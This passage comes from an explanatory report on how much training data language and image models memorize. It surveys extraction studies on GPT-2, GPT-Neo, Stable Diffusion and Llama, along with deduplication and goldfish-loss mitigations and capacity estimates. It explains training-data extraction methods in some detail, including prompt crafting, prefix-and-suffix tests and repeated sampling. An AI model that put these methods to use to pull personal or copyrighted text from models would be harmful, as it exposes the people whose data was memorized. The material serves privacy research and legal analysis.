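Here τ is the amount each miss adds to the expected error, and it depends on how common the subgroups are. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subgroups, where the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup, and each of these that the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to the expected error. A model that does not fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable, which is about 15% when there are ten classes.

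He also defines how strongly a model has memorized a label as the probability that it gets an example right when that example is in the training set, minus the probability when it is not. The average of this difference over the training set is expected to equal the gap between training and test accuracy. A small gap therefore limits memorization on average, but a model can still memorize a few examples completely and the rest hardly at all.

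Feldman's result does not by itself explain why models reproduce text verbatim, because remembering that a picture shows a bird is very different from storing the picture. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) came closer to explaining this in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* They described prediction problems, including a variant of next-symbol prediction, in which any sufficiently accurate training method must encode nearly all the information in many of its examples, even when most of it is irrelevant to the task. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) suggests that memorization is also necessary in certain simplified problems with binary data when only one relevant example is available.

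It is uncertain how much of this applies to real language models. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments on images and text have supported Feldman's account, but that nobody yet knows how well the theoretical settings represent typical datasets. No theorem shows that a useful chatbot must be able to recite a stranger's phone number. The theory does count against treating memorization as simply a fault, as OpenAI did when it blamed overfitting, because some memorization may help make a model accurate on rare cases.

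### What the numbers cover

Even if GPT-2 had memorized all 604 samples in full, they would total less than a megabyte of its 40 gigabytes of training data. The 33.5% success rate measures how well the team could spot memorized text, not how often it appears in GPT-2's ordinary output, because the team had selected the candidates for looking memorized.

Carlini and colleagues found memorized text in 604 of 600,000 GPT-2 samples, or 0.1%, which is the figure closest to an ordinary rate. They call it "an extremely loose lower bound" because they checked only 1,800 of the samples. The prompts were a few words of web text or nothing at all, with nothing deceptive in them, and the skill was in sorting the results afterwards. The team also found a memorized passage among 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published from GPT-3, GPT-2's successor.

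Better prompts would have recovered more. Under greedy decoding, GPT-2 produced 25 correct digits of pi when prompted with "3.14159", but 799 when prompted with "pi is 3.14159". The original short prompts did not reliably reproduce the samples from the web-prompted batch, but the team could reproduce nearly all of them by supplying the full text that came before the memorized part.

The attack was also untargeted, so it could not retrieve a chosen person's details on demand. GPT-2 was a single model from 2019, trained for about 12 passes over a dataset that is small by later standards, and it had no chatbot training or output filter. Results from GPT-2 could not establish how much other models had memorized. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could extract gigabytes of training data from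 newer models.

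## How memorization grows with model size and repetition

The attack on GPT-2 showed that a large language model can memorize training text, but not how much it memorizes or what makes memorization more likely. Carlini and colleagues studied both questions in "Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" (2022), which Meta and Andreessen Horowitz later cited to the Copyright Office. The researchers tested four open-weight GPT-Neo models, with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters (the largest is also known as GPT-J). All four were trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte collection of books, web pages and code, so the researchers could look up which text was in the training data and how many times it appeared.

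Testing every passage in the Pile would have taken one graphics processor more than 30 years, so the team drew samples. A uniformly random sample gives a fair estimate for the whole dataset, but it includes almost no heavily repeated passages because they are rare. To study repetition, the team built a weighted sample with equal numbers of passages at each level of duplication, such as 1,000 passages with 6 to 8 copies in the Pile and 1,000 with 724 to 861. They did this for lengths from 50 to 500 tokens, which gave about 500,000 passages. They ran the prefix-and-suffix test on each one, with the last 50 tokens as the suffix.

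### Three log-linear relationships

On the weighted sample, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. The four models fell almost exactly on a straight line when the team plotted that share against the logarithm of model size. The 1.3-billion-parameter model completed 40% of the passages, so the line is roughly:

extractable share (%) ≈ 40 + 19 × log₁₀(parameters ÷ 1.3 billion)

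The 6-billion-parameter model is 4.6 times as large as the 1.3-billion-parameter one. The logarithm of 4.6 is about 0.66, and 19 times 0.66 is about 13, so the line rises about 13 points, to 53%. For the smallest model, which is about a tenth the size of the 1.3-billion-parameter one, the line gives 21%. Each doubling in size adds about 6 points. The line cannot hold for all sizes, because it would pass 100% at a little under 2 trillion parameters.

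Larger GPT-2 models, trained on different text, did no better on these prompts than smaller ones, so better guessing does not fully explain the growth in memorization. A larger model also does not memorize everything that a smaller one does. One conference announcement in the Pile breaks off mid-word, at "United Kingdo". The 125-million-parameter model reproduced the error, while the 6-billion-parameter model corrected it to "Kingdom" and so failed the exact-match test.

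The extractable share also rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies, from 2 to about 900 copies. The models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies. Given 150 tokens of context, the 2.7-billion-parameter model completed 53.6% of passages with 100 copies. The share also rose linearly with the logarithm of prefix length, from 33% with 50 tokens of context to 65% with 450, or about 10 percentage points per doubling.

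These percentages come from a sample that contained a lot of repeated text. In the random sample, the 125-million-parameter model completed 4% of 1,000-token passages and the 6-billion-parameter model completed 7%, so a 48-fold increase in size added only 3 percentage points. GPT-2 XL, which had not trained on the Pile, completed 2%. The team used these comparisons to estimate that at least 1% of the Pile is extractable from the largest model. This estimate misses some copying because the test counted an output only if it matched the expected continuation. When the team also counted outputs that matched text elsewhere in the Pile, the number of matches for passages with 100 copies roughly doubled.

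### Removing duplicates

Web datasets contain a lot of repeated text. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence of garbled wedding advice appeared 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of English web pages. C4's creators had already tried to remove duplicates.

Lee and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models: one on the original C4 dataset, one on a version without near-duplicate documents, and one on a version without repeated runs of 50 or more tokens. They then generated 100,000 unprompted samples from each model and counted the tokens that belonged to a 50-token run copied from the training data.

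| Training data | Share of output copied from training data, after one pass |
|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% |
| Repeated 50-token runs removed | 0.14% |

The deduplicated models predicted new text about as well as the original model, and sometimes better. Training them also took less computation, because deduplication shrank the datasets by up to 19%.

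The first row bears directly on the claim that models reproduce training data only rarely or under abnormal use, because it measures how much of everything the model wrote without a prompt was copied. Lee and colleagues found a still higher rate, over 5%, in about 200,000 samples from the publicly released GPT-Neo 1.3B. However, these models had no chatbot training, and much of the copied text was relatively harmless. The researchers did not try to distinguish stock phrases from personal details such as phone numbers.

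*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) measured how the number of copies of a passage in the training data affects how often models generate it. In the models tested, which had 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, a passage with 10 copies appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. If output were proportional to the number of copies, it would have appeared 10 times as often.

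Kandpal and colleagues did not establish the reason. Part of it may be that small increases in each token's probability compound. Raising every token's probability by 15% makes a 50-token passage about 1,000 times more likely.

They also generated a million samples from each of two of Lee and colleagues' models. The one trained without repeated runs of text emitted about 20 times less training text than the one trained on the original C4. Doubling the number of passes over the data roughly tripled how often a model regenerated training text. A developer who removes every duplicate and then trains for a dozen passes, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, therefore reintroduces some of the repetition.

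### Near-duplicates and single copies

Deduplication worked less well on the most repeated text. When Carlini and colleagues tested the same C4 models with the prefix-and-suffix method, removing repeated runs cut the memorized share from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, but made no difference for passages with more than about 100 copies. They suspected that the deduplication software had missed many variants of those passages.

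Variants are common on the web. Lee and colleagues found flight advertisements that were identical except for the cities, dates and number of flights, and a news agency report that ran on different sites with different opening words. Their exact-match search removes repeated text only if at least 50 tokens in a row are the same. Their near-duplicate search compares whole documents, so it can miss a paragraph shared by two otherwise different pages.

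*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment on how much such variants contribute to memorization. The researchers planted sequences in a model's training data, then tried to tell from the model's behavior which sequences it had seen. A score of 0.5 meant guessing and 1 meant perfect identification. A single copy gave a score of 0.59, and ten exact copies gave 0.90. Ten copies with four tokens changed in each gave 0.87, and with about a third of the tokens changed, the score was 0.68. If the changes are evenly spaced, the copies can share no 50-token run, so a filter like Lee and colleagues' would miss them. The score measures whether a sequence left a trace in the weights, not whether anyone could extract it.

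Text that appears only once in the training data is harder to extract than repeated text, but there is far more of it. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports results for Comma, an open model, from 1,000 prompts taken from its training data, with ten attempts at each. When the 100-token source passage occurred only once in the data, the model reproduced the next 50 tokens in 0.9% of attempts. When the passage occurred ten or more times, the rate was 48.5%, although only 26 prompts were in that group. Those 26 prompts produced about three-fifths of all copied outputs, and the 938 single-copy prompts produced most of the rest. Removing every exact duplicate would therefore have left a substantial part of the copying in place.

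Some of these single-copy passages may have had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, and others may have been predictable. Carlini and colleagues found that the rarely repeated passages memorized by the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model tended to be easy to complete. They also found passages with thousands of copies that the model failed to reproduce exactly, often because a few unimportant characters differed. The number of copies therefore predicts the average well over many passages, but doesn't reliably predict whether the model memorized a particular one.

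### Newer models and larger datasets

Within a family of models trained on the same data, larger ones still memorize more. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found this in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports the same for newer Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Exact extraction from the smaller model was too rare for a stable comparison, so the researchers measured partial overlap instead.

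Memorization also keeps growing at larger model sizes. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model produced many more near-verbatim passages from books than the smaller versions did. A larger model sometimes reproduced verbatim a passage that a smaller one had reproduced with slight errors. As of November 2026, researchers still cited the log-linear relationship between memorization and model size as the standard result. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) cites it and notes that little work exists on such laws for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset.

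Model size is a poor guide to memorization across model families. Carlini and colleagues repeated their test on Meta's OPT models, which were trained on a deduplicated dataset that overlapped with the Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model had memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model. The team could not tell whether Meta's data preparation explained the result or whether the test passages differed slightly from OPT's training text.

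The training task also matters. Google's T5 models learn to fill in missing pieces of a text instead of continuing it. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters perfectly restored only 3.5% of passages with 100 copies, while the similarly sized GPT-Neo model could continue 53.6%. Memorization also rose less consistently with the number of copies in T5 models. They restored passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196, because many of the less repeated passages were mostly blank space.

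Memorization increases with model size but decreases as the training dataset grows. *Hubble* (2025), which introduces a set of open models built for studying memorization, recommends that developers dilute sensitive text by training on more data overall, so that each passage makes up a smaller share of the training data. It also recommends placing sensitive text early in training, which gives the model time to forget it. The researchers caution that dilution may reduce memorization without removing every privacy or copyright concern.

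In the fill-in-the-middle experiments, the models recalled repeated excerpts much better when the prompt began at the start of an excerpt than at a random point inside it. A tester who prompts only from the middle of documents will therefore find less than the model has memorized.

The evidence supports the direction of all three relationships but not a universal formula. The 19-point slope was measured for GPT-Neo on a weighted sample, so it is not a sound basis for predicting how much a current model has memorized.

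### The rates that developers publish

Several developers now test their own models and report a memorization rate. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes Google's procedure for Gemma, its family of open-weight models. Google samples training text uniformly across sources and runs the prefix-and-suffix test with 50 tokens in each part. It counts both exact matches and approximate ones, which are outputs within an edit distance of 10%.

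By this measure, Google's rates have fallen sharply. *Gemma* (2024) reports that the first generation memorized at about the same rate as PaLM, an older and much larger Google model. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports rates below 0.1% for the second generation. Google reports that Gemma 3 memorizes significantly less than all its earlier models, with little difference between the versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar decline in Google's commercial models. Larger models no longer necessarily have noticeably higher rates on a sample of this kind.

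*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports higher memorization rates for Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, averaging 1.13% and 3.91% in tests with sequence lengths of 50 and 1,000. Meta calls these rates low and roughly on par with Llama 2 at equal size. Meta sampled its test passages differently from Google and used different training data, so the figures do not show that Llama memorizes ten or forty times as much as Gemma.

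Exact matches are also becoming a less complete measure of memorization. In the first Gemma models, allowing for small differences raised the count by about 50%. In Gemma 3, the approximate rate was roughly 24 times the exact rate. Both rates fell from one generation to the next, so the wider gap is not a sign of growing memorization, but the exact rate for Gemma 3 leaves out almost all the text that the model can reproduce at least approximately.

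A low percentage can still be a lot of text, since 0.1% of a one-trillion-token training set is a billion tokens. Most passages in a uniform sample occur only once or a few times in the training set, so the average is a poor estimate for repeated passages, which a model is most likely to have memorized.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested how much the choice of passages matters. They used VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter Google model trained with differential privacy, which protects repeated sequences less well. Google had tested about a million uniformly sampled passages and found no memorization. Diwan and colleagues instead took 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, and VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, from a family with reported memorization rates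 below 0.1%, completed 10.9%.

Diwan and colleagues did not have access to Google's training data and did not include a control model that had never seen the passages, so some of these matches may be due to predictable text. Predictability can't explain all of them, because VaultGemma also correctly completed a SHA-1 hash, a long string of letters and digits that looks random, when given the first half.

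The two results are compatible. Google's sample gives a better estimate of the average across the training data, while the repeated passages are a better test of whether any of it can be extracted. An average near zero doesn't show that a model holds no training text.

In a footnote to its Gemma 3 report, Google says it does not mean to imply that a model "contains" its training data in the sense of holding a copy, only that the model is in certain cases "statistically able to generate such training data". The footnote repeats the existence claim from Google's 2023 filing, and it appears in the same section as a measurement of how often the model reproduces training text token for token. Like the earlier denials, the claim is defensible only as a statement about the format in which the weights hold the text.

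### Leaving tokens out: the goldfish loss

Deduplication changes the training data, but developers can also change what the model learns from it. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, proposed a small modification to next-token training called the goldfish loss. The model reads the whole text as usual, but the training program ignores its prediction error on a fraction of the tokens, such as one in four:

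goldfish loss = average of −log P(token | all earlier tokens), over the kept tokens only

The model never learns to predict a passage's dropped tokens. To recite the passage, it has to guess them from its general knowledge of language, and one wrong guess usually makes the rest of the continuation diverge from the original. Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a 256-token passage. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.999, it recites the passage 77% of the time. If every third token was dropped in training and the model gives the correct token a probability of only 0.95 at those positions, it succeeds about 1% of the time. The effect is much smaller for short passages. For 16 tokens, the chance falls only from 98% to 75%.

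The method has to drop the same tokens every time a passage occurs. If it chose different ones for each copy, the model would eventually learn every token from one copy or another. In the version by Hans and colleagues, the 13 tokens before each token therefore determine whether it is dropped, so a passage has the same gaps even on pages with different headers or advertisements.

Researchers tested the goldfish loss under conditions designed to cause memorization, training a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. The model memorized 84 of the articles verbatim with ordinary training, and none when one token in four was left out of the loss calculation. In a more realistic test, they trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 passages that each occurred 50 times. When they left out one token in three or four,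 the model reproduced little more of those passages than a model that had never seen them.

Dropping tokens requires additional training, which Hans and colleagues describe as "not a free lunch." The model reads each dropped token but learns nothing from predicting it, so with one in four dropped, it has to read 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion. With that extra text, it predicted new text about as well as an ordinary model. Its scores on standard benchmarks were similar even without the extra text.

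*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested a milder version of the goldfish method that dropped only 2% of tokens, which by the same arithmetic requires about 2% more training text. Benchmark results were as good as or better than those of ordinary training. The researchers gave models 50 tokens of a book and scored how much of the next 500 they reproduced in the right order, with 1 meaning all of it. After seeing a passage 128 times, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4.

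However, such a low rate works best on long passages. If a method drops 2% of tokens at random, about 36% of 50-token passages contain no dropped token, so a model could still memorize many of them in full.

The goldfish loss has also worked on very large models. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that dropping half the tokens reduced exact matches in models with 70 and 405 billion parameters to about the level for text they had not trained on in the experiment. Exact matches still rose slightly in the larger model as training went on. The researchers thought it had probably memorized the dropped tokens earlier, when its developer first trained it on Wikipedia. To get the full benefit, a developer therefore has to use the method from the start.

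The developers of Apertus, two open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, did so. To test the result, they inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, into the training data at different frequencies. *Apertus* (2025) reports that both models scored about 0.18 on the same kind of overlap measure, no more than for unrelated Gutenberg texts, regardless of prompt length or how often a passage appeared in training. This is strong evidence that a developer can train a large model without the steep rise in memorization that Carlini and colleagues found in GPT-Neo.

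Training a model with goldfish loss does not guarantee that nothing can be extracted from it. Hans and colleagues warn that near-duplicates of a passage can leak it if their differences cause the method to drop different tokens from each version. They also found that an attacker who tries many continuations at once can recover more text, especially when the method drops fewer tokens. Although a goldfish model cannot easily recite a long passage, a tester who already has the text can often still tell that the model trained on it.

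## Image generators and the argument from file size

The best-known versions of the size claim concern image generators. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022, is a file of a few gigabytes, and its training images came from a collection of about five billion. In 2023 three artists sued Stability AI, the image generator company Midjourney and the online art community DeviantArt, alleging that Stable Diffusion contained compressed copies of their work. The companies moved to dismiss the case, *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*. In a 2023 order on those motions, a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarized their reply that "five billion images could not possibly be compressed into an active program."

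Others divided the model's size by the number of training images. Walsh (2023) wrote in *How We Think About Copyright and AI Art*, for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that four gigabytes for more than five billion images comes to "less than one byte of information per image." A website defending the technology, quoted in the blog post *the AI art debate*, put the figure at "on the order of a byte or so." AI News reported 2.3 billion training images, which works out to nearly two bytes each. One byte can store a single letter, while even a small image file contains thousands of bytes.

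Professor Brox, a technical expert in Getty Images' English lawsuit against Stability AI, gave a more careful version of the argument. According to the High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), he put the image collection at about 220 terabytes and the weights of the early Stable Diffusion versions at 3.44 gigabytes, and concluded that it is "impossible to store all training images in the weights."

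### From "not all" to "none"

As an argument that the model holds no copies, the size claim runs as follows:

1. The training images take up about 220 terabytes.
2. The model takes up 3.44 gigabytes.
3. The model therefore has less than one byte for each of five billion images.
4. Nobody can reconstruct a picture from one byte.
5. Therefore the model contains no copies of its training images.

The first four steps are sound, although the average depends on which images one counts. Researchers who later tested Stable Diffusion put its training set at 160 million images, which would leave about 21 bytes for each, still far too little for a photograph.

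The fifth step does not follow, because it assumes that every image gets about the same share of the file. A memory stick with a thousand photographs from a collection of five billion also holds less than a byte per photograph in the collection. At the average file size in Brox's figures, about 44 kilobytes, 3.44 gigabytes can hold about 78,000 complete images. File size therefore limits how many images a model can hold, but does not rule out tens of thousands.

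Brox's conclusion was about *all* training images, and it is correct. The technical experts in the case also agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of some of them. EFF made the same distinction at first, writing that the model cannot store all of its training images and setting aside "whether it stores a copy of any of them." But its next paragraph, which begins "So the model isn't storing copies," drops that distinction.

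The artists had alleged in their original complaint that the model could produce a copy of any of its training images, and compared it to "a directory on your computer of billions of JPEG image files." The size argument is a good answer to both that allegation and Mostaque's boast about re-creating any training image. The artists quoted the boast in their amended complaint, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024).

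Image generators do not divide their capacity equally among training images, because repeated images change the weights more than others. Storing an image can also take much less information than its file size suggests. A model that has learned from millions of portraits what faces, hair and studio lighting look like needs to retain only the details that distinguish one portrait from the rest.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

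Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and most other image generators of that period are diffusion models, which are networks that remove noise from images. During training, a program takes an image and mixes it with random noise:

noised image = √a × original image + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a varies from 1, which leaves the image unchanged, to 0, which leaves only noise. The network receives the noised image, usually with a caption, and predicts the noise the program added. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error of the prediction.

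To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and the user's prompt. The network predicts the noise, the software removes a little of it, and the two steps repeat until a clean picture remains. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed representation of the picture, which a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end.

The software never looks up a training image, but a network that can predict the noise in a picture can also predict the picture underneath. Many different pictures fit a caption like "a photograph of a horse on the moon," so different starting noise leads to different results. But if the network has learned one specific photograph for a caption, almost any starting noise can lead to that photograph. Memorized images therefore tend to come out nearly the same each time, and testers can find them by looking for these repeats.

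### Near-copies from Stable Diffusion

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model with 890 million parameters. They expected repeated images to be the most likely to have been memorized, as with text. They used software to summarize each of the 160 million training images as 512 numbers, compared the summaries to find near-duplicates, and selected the 350,000 most duplicated images. They then generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, 175 million in total.

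To find candidates, the team looked for prompts where at least 10 of the 500 pictures were nearly identical to one another. Comparing whole pictures was misleading, since many scored as similar only because they had the same gray background, so the team cut each picture into 16 tiles and compared the pair of tiles that differed most.

They then compared the candidates with the original training images by measuring the root-mean-square difference between pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted a picture as extracted if the difference was at most 0.15. For comparison, saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. The extracted photograph of Ann Graham Lotz differed from the original by 0.031.

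The team extracted 94 images by this rule, then inspected the 1,000 strongest candidates by eye, which brought the total to 109. Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs of a recognizable person, and most of the others showed products, logos or posters. About a third (35%) carried an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free reuse. The rule excluded recognizable pictures that did not closely match any training image, such as a convincing one of Barack Obama.

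The 109 images disprove the claim that the model holds no copies, and they would fit within its file size. At 44 kilobytes each, they would take up less than 5 megabytes, or about 0.14% of the model.

The extracted images are a small share of the training set, about one in 1.5 million. This is a minimum, because the team tried only 350,000 captions, but those captions belonged to the images most likely to have been memorized. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. The team also tried the 10,000 images that were least like any others in the training set and extracted none. The study therefore gives no reason to think that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had memorized a typical artist's picture that appeared online once.

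EFF understated the risk for images the model had memorized. It cited research on diffusion models and wrote that the chance of duplicating a training image was "literally less than one in a million," even with a prompt designed to do so. That figure fits the study only if one divides the 109 images by the whole training set. About one in 3,200 of the captions the team tried led to a near-copy. For a caption to count, at least 10 of 500 attempts had to produce matching images, so a user who typed one of the successful captions had roughly a 2% or better chance of getting a near-copy on each try.

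### Other image models

The share of images a model memorizes depends on how it was trained. Nasr and colleagues also tested Imagen, a 2-billion-parameter generator that Google had not released. Its developers had written that they "do not find over-fitting to be an issue," much as people had assumed about GPT-2. The team tried the 1,000 most duplicated prompts and extracted 23 images, a rate of 2.3%. The rate for Stable Diffusion was much lower, but the two are not directly comparable because the team's Stable Diffusion test included much less duplicated images.

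The unusual images allow a better comparison. The team extracted three of 500 from Imagen, and each appeared only once in its training data, so duplication is not strictly necessary for extraction. The team attributed the difference between the models to Imagen's larger size, longer training and smaller dataset.

The researchers also trained 16 small diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 tiny pictures. Among about a million generated pictures, they found copies of 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the collection. They counted a generated picture as a copy only if it was unusually close to one training image compared with the next most similar ones. A fixed limit on pixel differences did not work, because almost any picture of a blue sky matched some other blue sky.

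In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney version 4, using far less computation than earlier attacks. Some were "template verbatims," Webster's term for outputs that reproduce most of a training image but vary part of it. A test that compares whole images can miss these. Webster found that newer systems produced them even after developers had removed duplicates from the training data, a problem similar to that of near-duplicate web pages in language models.

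Later research extended extraction to models that do not take text prompts, which are harder to attack because a tester cannot steer them with a caption. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, describes a method that trains a classifier on a model's own output and uses it in place of captions. It also reports that removing duplicates from the training data reduces extraction.

These attacks require more than access to the model. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier methods relied on aids such as known captions, access to the training set, or several models trained on different parts of it. Someone without any of these may be unable to recover an image that the model has memorized. This makes extraction a smaller threat to privacy in practice, but extraction still tests the argument from file size, because a caption of a few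 words does not contain the photograph.

### How much a language model can hold

Text takes up much less space than pictures, so the gap between the size of the training data and the size of the model is smaller for language models, but it is still large. How much training text could fit in a model depends on how much information each weight can hold, which can't be determined from the file size alone. Developers commonly store each weight as 16 or 32 bits, but many of those bits may not help the model memorize its training data.

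Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity directly in *How much do language models memorize?* They first had to separate memorization from generalization. In their example, a model that correctly answers "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" may have memorized the answer from its training data or learned to do the calculation.

Their solution treats a language model as a tool for compressing text. With a standard technique called arithmetic coding, software can store a text to which a model gives probability p in about −log₂ p bits. A text that the model predicts well therefore takes up very little space. Morris and colleagues compare the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language, usually a larger one trained on much more data:

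bits memorized = log₂(probability from the model ÷ probability from the reference model)

If the reference model predicts the text better, the result counts as zero.

Suppose a reference model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.25. It then needs 2 bits to encode each token and 100 bits to encode the passage. If the tested model gives each token a probability of 0.5, it needs only 50 bits, so it has memorized the other 50. At 0.99 per token, it needs less than 1 bit for the whole passage and has memorized nearly all 100. If the tested model can calculate 2¹⁰⁰, that ability does not count as memorization, provided that the reference model can calculate it too.

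This measure is broader than extraction, because it also counts partial traces that nobody could turn back into text.

To find the most a model can memorize, Morris and colleagues ruled out generalization. They trained small GPT-2-style models, with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so each sequence carries 704 bits. Random sequences have no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict one better than chance only by memorizing it.

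Each model memorized more as the researchers added sequences, until it reached a limit. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. Across models of different sizes, it was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight as 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

This result strengthens one part of the size argument. A 16-bit weight holds less than a quarter of the information that 16 bits could hold, so a model has even less room for its training data than a comparison of file sizes suggests.

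Morris and colleagues then trained models on real web text from which they had carefully removed duplicates. While a dataset was small enough to fit within a model's capacity, the model mostly memorized it. Once the dataset exceeded that capacity, the model memorized less of each passage and began to learn general patterns. Models trained on the largest datasets completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. The researchers concluded that all the remaining successful extraction in these experiments was due to generalization.

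This is strong evidence for the companies' view when it comes to ordinary text that occurs once in a very large dataset. It doesn't cover repeated text, because the researchers removed it. After the usual deduplication, 1–2% of their 64-token sequences were still duplicates, and they took these out because they found that duplicates distorted the extraction rates. Commercial training sets still contain many such repeats.

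### An illustrative ceiling

The capacity estimate makes it possible to calculate roughly how much text a larger model could hold. For a model with 70 billion parameters, such as the largest version of Llama 2:

70 billion × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits = 31.5 gigabytes

A training set of 15 trillion tokens is roughly 45 to 60 terabytes of plain text, at three to four bytes per token. Morris and colleagues give a lower figure of about 7 terabytes. By either figure, 31.5 gigabytes is less than half a percent of the training data, so the model cannot hold all of it.

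But 31.5 gigabytes is enough to hold about 210,000 novels as compressed text. A novel of about 90,000 words takes up around 500 kilobytes as plain text, and good compression reduces that to about 150 kilobytes.

This number is an illustrative upper limit, not an estimate of how many novels any model has memorized. It assumes that the 3.6-bit figure still holds for a model thousands of times larger than the ones in the random-text experiment, that the model stores text as efficiently as a good compression program, and that it uses its whole capacity for novels. That would leave no room for grammar, facts or computer code, so a useful model must hold far fewer novels.

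The number of bits per parameter is also uncertain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) sets the 3.6-bit figure beside an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits, which they obtained by training models on made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits, from a similar experiment in which a different family of models had to memorize random labels. The ceiling changes in proportion:

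| What the models memorized | Bits per parameter | Capacity at 70 billion parameters | Novels at 150 kilobytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.8 | 7 gigabytes | about 47,000 |
| Made-up facts (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 17.5 gigabytes | about 117,000 |
| Random text (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 31.5 gigabytes | 210,000 |

Even at the lowest estimate, the model has plenty of room for the books that matter in a copyright dispute. A thousand complete novels would take up about 2% of its capacity at 0.8 bits per parameter, and about half a percent at 3.6 bits.

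## Whole books in an open-weight model: Llama 3.1

A model large enough to store thousands of novels has not necessarily memorized any of them. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Experts for both sides tested how much of those books Llama would reproduce. The results favored Meta and gave the rarity claim some of its best support in court.

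### The 50-word evidence

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarized both sides' tests of Llama. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make a model regurgitate its training data, which Meta calls "adversarial prompting," and could not get any Llama model to output more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert, Cristina Lopes, chose the Llama model that regurgitated most readily and got 50 tokens in 60% of her tests. She also testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books. Chhabria concluded that nobody could currently use Llama to read the books.

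Meta's lawyers wrote in the company's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that Llama would output at most a single passage of "roughly 50 tokens" per book, on average. They also cited testimony by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that language models usually cannot reproduce a novel or a chapter, and probably not a paragraph either, but might output a famous quotation that appears thousands of times in the training data.

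The results of these tests depended on more than what was in the weights. Meta had given its models further training to stop them from outputting memorized text, and Chhabria wrote that these "mitigations" appeared to have worked. Fifty tokens is also the usual length of the suffix in extraction tests, and a test that stops there cannot find a longer passage. Chhabria did not say how much text the experts let the models generate.

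### Counting attempts

The experts reported how much text they extracted. Hayes and colleagues had proposed measuring how often extraction succeeds, because a user can try the same prompt many times. Their measure, probabilistic extraction, relates the number of attempts to the chance that at least one produces the passage word for word.

Suppose each attempt produces the passage with probability q. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. So:

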